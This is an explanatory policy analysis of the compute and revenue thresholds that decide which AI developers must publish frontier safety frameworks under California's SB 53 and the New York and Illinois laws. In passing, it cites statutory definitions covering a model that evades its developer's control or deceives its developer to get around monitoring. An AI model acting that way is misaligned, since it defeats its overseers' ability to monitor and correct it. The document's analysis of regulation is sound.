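# Which AI Developers Must Publish Safety Frameworks: The Compute, Revenue and Spending Thresholds

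## What the laws require and how they sort developers

A frontier AI framework is a document that explains how an AI developer assesses and limits the risk of catastrophe from its most advanced models. The largest developers began publishing these documents voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require some developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Whether a developer must do so depends on how much computation it used to train a model and on its yearly revenue.

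### From voluntary practice to legal duty

California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The statute, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a person done the same, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

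A framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's own thresholds for recognizing dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies when it finds them, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased models, and its handling of risks from models it uses only in-house. SB 53 leaves the substance to the developer. It sets no level at which a capability becomes too dangerous, and it requires the developer to describe its approach to outside assessment but not to commission any. Once the developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's wording is a little stricter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

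Much of this was already industry practice. In May 2024, twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts these commitments among the sources of the present consensus on published safety frameworks. California's legislators acknowledged the practice in the preamble to SB 53, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient." New York's legislators adopted almost the same finding. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

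### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the law's start date as January 1, 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, the same day its sponsor announced the signing in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). She had already agreed with the legislature to change the act, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments aligned the act with California's. They replaced an earlier coverage test based on what a developer had spent on training. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

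Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the act's main addition. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, on January 1, 2028, under the final text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

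The definitions that decide coverage are nearly identical in all three states. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, says the laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set." A developer covered by one law will usually be covered by the others, with some local exceptions. New York's act, for instance, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research on AI at accredited New York colleges and universities.

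### Sorting developers by compute and revenue

All three laws concern foundation models, which are AI models trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition covers the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but not a model that can only read X-rays.

During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations these adjustments require, not the number performed per second. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, though the statutes also count integer operations. The legal threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a quadrillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach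 it, and ten thousand such chips together would take just under four months.

The terms "open-weight" and "distillation" also matter for who escapes the laws. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can produce a capable model with far less computation. The statutory definitions mention neither, but they treat releasing a frontier model's weights as deployment, because to "deploy" a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying.

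With these terms in place, the sorting comes down to two questions, which a developer has to take in order:

1. Has the developer trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations? If not, it has no duties under any of the three laws. If so, the model is a frontier model, the developer is a frontier developer, and the next question applies.
2. Did the developer and its affiliates (the companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it) together have more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year? If not, the developer stays a frontier developer, with a short list of duties. If so, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework.

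Neither the compute test, which applies to a model, nor the revenue test, which applies to a company, is enough on its own to trigger the framework duty. A retailer with $50 billion in sales and a modest in-house language model has no duties under these laws. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but it need not write a framework. In California and New York, a developer gains that status once it has begun a training run and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold.

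### What each tier must do

Summaries of these laws often conflate the two tiers. CSIS, for example, describes SB 53 as covering only models above 10^26 operations whose developers had at least $500 million in revenue, which omits the lower tier. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that the RAISE Act imposed incident reporting on "both big and small models." The amended act does apply this duty to companies with small revenues, but only for models above the compute threshold. The table follows the statutory texts, including New York's final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

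| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, with basic facts | Yes, adding summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about compliance with its framework |
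| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | California and Illinois | California and Illinois, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and comply with a framework | No | Yes (Illinois from 2028) |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | New York and Illinois |
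| Commission a yearly independent audit | No | Illinois, from 2028 |

A lower-tier developer's transparency report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Either kind of developer can include the required information in a longer document, such as the model card that many companies already publish at release.

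California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

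The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois works much like a registration. It names the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contacts, and a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current one on file. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

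Under these rules, the revenue threshold matters more to the public than the compute threshold. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold need not publish anything about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to a state office, but those reports are exempt from public-records requests. Enforcement is also weaker, because each state's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from them, and New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face those fines.

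### Thresholds as stand-ins for risk

The laws use numerical thresholds to separate developers of the most advanced models from smaller developers. A law that required every developer of a foundation model to write a catastrophic-risk framework would cover university groups and small companies whose models pose no such danger. SB 53's preamble states the aim of following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

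Governor Newsom commissioned expert advice on such questions in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor of SB 53. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule." A regulator compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value, such as 10^26 operations. Entities above the value face more scrutiny than those below it. Such rules are common outside AI. US labor law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain recordkeeping, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely.

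Regulators care about the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster, but nobody can measure that chance directly, so the law uses a countable quantity as an imperfect proxy. A threshold also imposes a sharp cutoff, although most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. A model trained on 0.9 × 10^26 operations is unlikely to be much safer than one trained on 1.1 × 10^26, yet only the second brings its developer under the laws.

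The two tests are also proxies for different things. Policymakers have used training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities and for the misuse or harm that could follow from them. Revenue is a proxy for the developer's means, and SB 53 describes the upper tier as meant for "well-resourced frontier developers." Higher revenue doesn't make a company's model more dangerous, but a company that earned $600 million last year can more easily pay for the staff and testing that a framework requires than one that earned $400 million. The revenue test is therefore best understood as a judgment about who should bear the cost of compliance.

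Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone and suggested that it works best as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers that may deserve a closer look. They also cautioned against generic measures of company size. The three laws do use compute as the first filter, but the second is company revenue, not the evaluation of the model's capabilities that a closer look at risk would require.

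A practical argument for compute and revenue thresholds is that developers can apply them before training begins. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance because it has to budget for the hardware, and it already knows the previous year's revenue. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and evidence of the model's effects on the public comes later still, so a developer whose coverage depended on either could not be sure of its duties during training. However, the compute figure is harder for outsiders to check, because they may need to monitor the hardware used to train the model.

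## How to count training compute against the 10^26 line

The compute test requires a developer to add up the operations used to train its model. SB 53 defines which operations count, but it doesn't say how to measure them and allows no margin of error. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so most of the questions below arise there too.

### What the definition counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." Integer operations use whole numbers, while floating-point operations can also use numbers with a decimal point. Most AI training uses floating-point operations, but both kinds count, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integers.

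The total includes operations from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. These terms match the usual training stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, a model processes massive amounts of diverse data and acquires broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains it further on a specific data set to improve it in one domain. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones.

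The statute makes no exception for training that only makes a model safer, such as fine-tuning it to refuse criminal requests. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed exempting such work so that the accounting rules do not discourage it.

A developer can be covered before its training run ends, because the definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. Suppose a company starts a 150-day run on March 1 and plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate. It is a frontier developer from March 1, even though the running total will not reach 10^26 until day 125. If it also meets the revenue test, it needs a framework from that date. The better reading is that a model in training already counts as a frontier model, because requiring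 it to have already used 10^26 operations would leave the words "initiated the training of" with no effect.

Intent is easier to establish here than in many areas of law. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training a state-of-the-art model often takes tens of thousands of chips and that companies plan such runs carefully. Budgets and chip reservations would show how much compute a developer intended to use. A developer that planned to stay below the threshold would become a frontier developer when it passed the threshold or decided to pass it.

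### Two ways to estimate the total

Heim and Koessler found no standardized method for measuring training compute in 2024, and SB 53 did not supply one. The EU has official guidance because its AI Act imposes duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding in California, but developers there can use the two methods in the guidelines.

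The first method starts from the size of the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter (here another word for weight). About two of these run the model forward to make a prediction, and about four work backward to calculate how each parameter should change. The formula is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

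C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A developer that trains on the same data several times counts the tokens in each pass.

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
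| Mixture of experts: 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active, 30 trillion tokens | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^24 | No |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its component networks. The statute counts operations, and the chips perform almost none with the parameters a token skips, so P is the number of parameters active for each token. A developer that set P to all one trillion parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26 operations and wrongly conclude that the law covered its model.

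The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak that the chips achieve. Twenty thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization, together perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

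*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models for legal and other professional work, calculates training compute from hardware use. The largest training stage for the bigger of its two main models used 128 Nvidia B200 chips for just under 12 days. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per chip and an estimated utilization of 85%, this stage took 2.5 × 10^23 operations. All stages together took 4.6 × 10^23, less than 0.5% of the California threshold.

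Utilization was the least certain of the four quantities. The developer measured it on the smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. For one reinforcement learning stage, it measured 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. If the developer had assumed 30% throughout, its total would have been less than half as large.

Uncertainty of this size does not matter for a model this far below the threshold, but it could determine whether a model close to the threshold counts as above it. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. With that margin, an estimate of 8 × 10^25 means the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. SB 53 has no equivalent allowance, so a developer in this range should either use both methods and keep its hardware records or treat itself as covered.

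Low-precision arithmetic does not lower the count. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the run finishes sooner, but the number of operations stays about the same. The statute does not give less weight to operations that use fewer bits, and the European Commission also counts all operations equally. The main risk is an error in the hardware method: a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but enters the chip's 16-bit peak speed will report about half the true figure.

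It is less clear whether recomputation counts. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when needed. The Commission leaves these repeated operations out, while Casper and colleagues would count them because the hardware performs them. SB 53 refers to the computing power used to train the model, which more naturally includes them. If the software repeats the whole forward calculation, the count rises from six to eight operations per parameter per token. A run of 8 × 10^25 by the usual formula would then come to about 1.07 × 10^26.

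### Crossing the line after pre-training

A developer that uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.05 × 10^26 in total, so the finished model is a frontier model. If the developer planned both stages from the outset, it became a frontier developer when pre-training began. If it released the pre-trained model first and decided on reinforcement learning later, only the improved version is a frontier model. The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases that version.

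In this example, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on what the developer counts as reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, and the developer then updates the parameters according to how good they are. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every answer, generating the answers accounts for a quarter of the 2 × 10^25 operations, or 5 × 10^24. Leaving that out would bring the model's total to exactly 10^26, which is not "greater than" the threshold. However, the statute includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, and the model cannot learn from answers it has not generated, so generating them should count. *Thomson* even includes the chips that ran a separate model to grade the answers.

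Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and never more than about 14%, except for one small robotics model. They also thought remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. In the example above, reinforcement learning takes 24% as much compute as pre-training, and a rule that counted only pre-training would miss the model. California's broader count also removes any incentive to move work into the later stages.

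### Building on another developer's model

Many companies start from an open-weight model instead of training their own. It is unclear whether they must count the original developer's compute, because two definitions in the statute support different answers.

The definition of a frontier model appears to count compute cumulatively, adding later modifications to the original training run even if a different company made them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative, and Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, says the statute seems to require this. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model that had passed 10^26, it might become a frontier developer, although its core business has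 nothing to do with advancing AI. Airbnb might not know this had happened, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite answer. It depends on whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and a company that downloads finished weights has not used the computing power that produced them. The two definitions suggest that a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model, but that the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer unless its own training exceeded 10^26 operations. A lawyer could reply that the developer definition refers back to the model definition, including its sentence on cumulative compute. Still, the narrower reading fits the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and it gives each company a number it can calculate.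 The models in *Thomson* started from Qwen models, so on this reading their developer would count only its own 4.6 × 10^23 operations.

Under the narrower reading, Curl warns, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. Two companies could also split the training. If one pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and the other adds 5 × 10^25, the model's total passes the threshold but neither company's does. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together but has no such rule for their compute, so even two subsidiaries of the same parent could try this. A court might treat them as one developer, but the statute does not require it to.

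To address both problems, Casper and colleagues propose leaving out the compute behind open models that a developer obtains for free, since records of how others trained those models are often inconsistent. But they would treat formal partners as one developer, and they suggest that regulators count the compute behind any open model the developer itself released shortly before, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model and then finish training it without counting the earlier compute.

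California considered a more specific rule in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* also points out that the duty to report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model does not address modifications by an unaffiliated company. If that company is not a frontier developer, it owes no report.

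Curl would count compute cumulatively but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. He expects California's Department of Technology to make such a change, but the department lacks that power. According to another California Assembly analysis, the legislature tasked the department only with recommending changes each year, and removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. The legislature or a court will have to settle the question.

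### Distillation and synthetic data

When a developer uses a stronger "teacher" model to train a new "student" model, a process called distillation, SB 53 gives little support for counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The student has its own weights and its own original training run. It is not a modified version of the teacher, so the clause on changes to a preceding foundation model does not cover it. The European Commission also leaves out the teacher's training compute, although Casper and colleagues described an earlier draft of its guidelines as counting it. New York had a separate rule on distillation before it amended the RAISE Act.

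A company that trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, even if it never releases the teacher and only releases a smaller model distilled from it. If the company is a large frontier developer, its framework must also cover the risks of using the teacher internally. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the smaller model, even if that model has frontier capabilities and is the one the public uses. Curl is therefore only partly right to warn that a developer could bypass SB 53 through distillation.

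A developer that distills another company's model escapes the compute count more completely, because it never trained that model, known as the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training compute if the developer trained it, and would have developers estimate the compute used to answer any queries they buy from an outside provider. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its widely quoted $6 million training budget leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as one of its teachers.

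Running a teacher model to produce synthetic training data also takes compute. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens, which is 8% of the threshold. SB 53 counts "the original training run," and preparing data beforehand is not obviously part of that run. But the statute introduces its list of what counts with the words "shall include," so the list may not be complete.

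The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes samples the developer discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. A developer close to the California threshold would be prudent to count this compute too.

### Abandoned runs and compute used after training

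Compute from a failed run should count only if it contributed to the finished model. If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the operations up to that copy should count, but if the developer discards the weights and starts again, the first attempt should not. The Commission similarly excludes experiments that help only by teaching people something. Casper and colleagues, however, would count discarded branches of a project, because they fear developers could otherwise keep much of the work out of the total.

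A developer that starts a training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer when the run begins. If it stops the run for good at 6 × 10^25, it has not used more than 10^26 operations and no longer "intends to use" that many. It should therefore lose the status when it gives up the plan, although SB 53 has no procedure for this.

The statute counts only the computing power used to train a model, not the compute used to answer users' queries. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could undermine compute thresholds altogether, because a model trained below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it by using more compute for each answer. But extra compute eventually stops helping unless researchers find ways to use it. Counting query compute would be difficult, because a model's status would then depend on how people use it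 as well as how its developer trained it.

### Who can check the count

Developers count their own training compute, and SB 53 does not require them to disclose the total. Transparency reports do not have to include it. Casper and colleagues recommend an auditable report that itemizes each activity and justifies every estimate and exemption. Without such a report, outside researchers must estimate compute from whatever the developer discloses about parameters, tokens or hardware.

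Companies that rent out computing power are better placed to check, because they can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at its data or the design of its model. Heim and Koessler consider this a major advantage of compute over other measures. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this kind of estimate "compute accounting" and notes that a customer's total use sets an upper limit on any single training run. For example, a customer that rents 5,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second for 90 days cannot perform more than 3.9 × 10^25 operations, so it cannot have trained a frontier model on those chips alone.

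A larger total is weaker evidence, because the customer may have trained several models or used much of the compute to answer queries. If a developer splits a run across several clouds, no single provider can see all of it, and if the developer trains in its own data centers, there is no outside provider to observe the run. SB 53 does not require cloud companies to verify anything, but it protects certain employees who report violations of the act to the attorney general, and one of them could expose a false count.

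### Where the number came from, and why lawmakers chose compute

President Joe Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on October 30. Companies developing a model above 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. California adopted the order's wording almost unchanged, but left out a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

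The federal threshold was a precaution against future models. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* found no released model above it when Biden signed the order, and Heim and Koessler knew of no officially reported case by July 2024. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for such a training run would cost about $70 million. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 probably covered several models already on the market.

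President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. By then, SB 1047 and the US AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule, had also used the 10^26 threshold, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes. Federal policy later moved away from compute. Executive Order 14409 uses classified benchmarking to identify the models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

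Critics called the threshold arbitrary from the start. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model that large, as ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported in 2024. The people who drafted the rules conceded that compute was an imperfect starting point.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute, besides being known in advance, correlates with a model's capabilities and is easy to measure. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold leaves out most small companies and academic groups. Heim and Koessler consider the threshold difficult to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods will get a weaker model.

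Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in a 2024 essay that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, recommends that lawmakers consider other or additional tests, thresholds that change over time, and clearer rules for measuring operations.

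Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They agree that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but none of these links is reliable. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they therefore want compute used only as a first filter, and tests of the model itself used to decide which safety measures it needs. Such tests track risk more closely, but they are harder to carry out and come later.

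This defense works reasonably well for SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure, but it does not support treating a model below 10^26 operations as safe. The claim that compute is hard to evade has also weakened, because distillation and heavy use of compute at query time let a developer get more capability from fewer counted operations. Heim and Koessler foresaw that compute could become a worse proxy, but expected the change to be gradual.

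California has not acted on the request for clearer measurement rules. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a leading developer whose model falls just short of the threshold will probably pass it with the next one. The ambiguities matter more to companies that fine-tune or distill other developers' models, because their own training compute may remain below 10^26 for years.

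## How to count revenue against the $500 million line

Under California's SB 53, a developer with a frontier model must publish a framework if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in "annual gross revenues" in the preceding calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same test. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues" or explain when one company controls another, which matters in close cases.

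### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is what a company earns from its business before it subtracts any costs. A lab that sells $600 million in subscriptions is over the line even if it loses $3 billion after paying for chips and staff. Money from investors and lenders is not revenue, so a lab that has raised $5 billion but sold nothing is not over the line on its own. Spending doesn't count either, so a lab could spend billions on training and still fall below the line, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the test a "cost threshold."

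The definition makes no exception for revenue from outside AI or outside California. A carmaker with $30 billion in worldwide sales exceeds the $500 million line even if it has never sold an AI product, although this matters only if it has also trained a frontier model.

In a close case, the result could depend on how a lab records sales made through another company. Suppose a cloud provider sells $700 million of access to a lab's model, keeps $250 million and passes on the rest. The lab's revenue is $700 million if it records the full price customers paid, but $450 million if it records only its share. The word "gross" suggests the larger figure, but accounting rules sometimes require the smaller one, depending on which company is really making the sale.

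The other question is whether to count sales within a corporate group. If a lab sells $200 million of services to its parent, and the parent earns $400 million from outside customers, the two companies' revenues add up to $600 million. Consolidated accounts, which leave out sales within the group, would show $400 million. The consolidated figure seems the better measure, because only that amount came from outside the group. SB 53 does not settle either question, and legal summaries such as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) repeat its wording without addressing them. A developer whose status depends on the method would be safer using the higher figure.

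### Which year counts

A developer's status in any year depends on revenue from the year before. Suppose a lab with no affiliates has already trained a frontier model, and it earns $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. It does not need a framework during 2027, because only its 2026 revenue counts that year. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028.

If the lab's 2027 sales came in evenly, it would pass $500 million around the start of April and stay in the lower tier for the next nine months. During that time it could release new frontier models with only the basic transparency report. Growth this fast is unusual in most industries, but not in AI. Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic was on track to end the year with revenue at more than ten times its 2024 level.

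The lag also applies when revenue falls. If the lab's revenue fell to $300 million in 2028, the lab would remain a large frontier developer until the end of that year.

Because of the delay, a lab can see during 2027 that it will need a framework in 2028 and can start writing one. It should not wait for its final accounts, which may take weeks to complete, because SB 53 has no grace period after January 1.

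The figure must also cover the calendar year, so a company whose financial year ends in June has to add up its revenue from January to December separately. Start-ups often announce "run-rate" revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a growing company, this can be far higher than the calendar-year total. If a lab's revenue is $5 million in January and rises by $5 million each month, it reaches $60 million in December. The lab's run rate is then $720 million, but its revenue for the year is only $390 million, so it stays in the lower tier.

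### Whose revenue counts

A developer must add the revenue of its affiliates to its own. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. This includes a parent company, a parent's parent, subsidiaries, and companies that share an owner with the developer. New York's definition is the same, and its act expressly counts individuals as persons. If a founder controls both an AI lab and an unrelated satellite company, the two companies are therefore affiliates.

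A lab that has never sold anything can still be a large frontier developer if, for example, it is wholly owned by a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue. It becomes one as soon as it begins training a frontier model, because its parent's revenue from the preceding calendar year counts toward the $500 million line. The lab must publish the framework, since the parent does not become a frontier developer merely by owning it. Without this affiliate rule, a conglomerate could avoid the duty by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

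Other ownership arrangements are harder to assess because SB 53 does not define control. Federal securities rules, which define an affiliate in almost the same way, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, a contract or other means. A California court would not have to adopt that definition, but it would be a natural one to consult.

Suppose a technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of a lab that earns $100 million. If the company has one of seven board seats and no other special rights, it probably doesn't control the lab, so the lab stays below the $500 million line. The answer could change if the company can appoint most of the board or dismiss the chief executive. Rights to veto a budget or a merger fall between these cases, because they let an investor stop decisions but not make them. A contract to supply the lab's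 computing power gives the supplier leverage but is unlikely to amount to control on its own.

If one partner in a joint venture owns 60% of a lab and chooses its management, that partner is an affiliate and its revenue counts. If two partners own half each, neither can direct the lab alone, and SB 53 leaves open whether shared control is enough. New York's act provides a stronger basis for counting both partners' revenue. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the act's definition of a person includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert," so the two partners could count as one person that controls the lab. The same phrase might let New York treat two companies that split a training run as a single developer, which is harder under SB 53.

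Suppose a company with $20 billion in 2026 revenue buys a small frontier developer on July 1, 2027. The definition counts the revenue that the developer and "its affiliates" had in the preceding calendar year. On the most natural reading, the buyer's 2026 revenue counts as soon as the buyer becomes an affiliate, so the lab becomes a large frontier developer on July 1. This fits the purpose of the revenue test, which is to identify developers with ample resources, because the lab has access to its new parent's resources once the sale closes. One could argue instead that only companies that were already affiliates in 2026 count, which would delay the change until January 1, 2028. A careful buyer would still have a framework ready by the day the sale closes. On the first reading, a small lab that leaves a large group stops being a large frontier developer on the day of the sale.

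### Who can check the figure

Companies listed on US stock exchanges publish audited accounts, so anyone can check whether they pass the $500 million line. Private companies generally do not have to publish their revenue, so outsiders rely on company announcements, news reports and projections given to investors, which often use run rates.

A reported run rate is good enough when a company is far above the threshold. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion. That is about $3.9 billion a month, so the company will pass the revenue test for 2027 whatever its exact total for 2026. A reported run rate of $600 million doesn't settle the question for a private lab, because its calendar-year revenue could be above or below the threshold. Better evidence becomes available when a private company prepares to go public. According to Sacra, which researches private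 companies, Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and added financial statements through September 30 in early November.

California does not require developers to report their revenue or explain why they consider themselves below the threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A lawsuit could force a company to produce its accounts, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that its revenue had passed $500 million, which might come from an employee. SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally exclude accountants. However, California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

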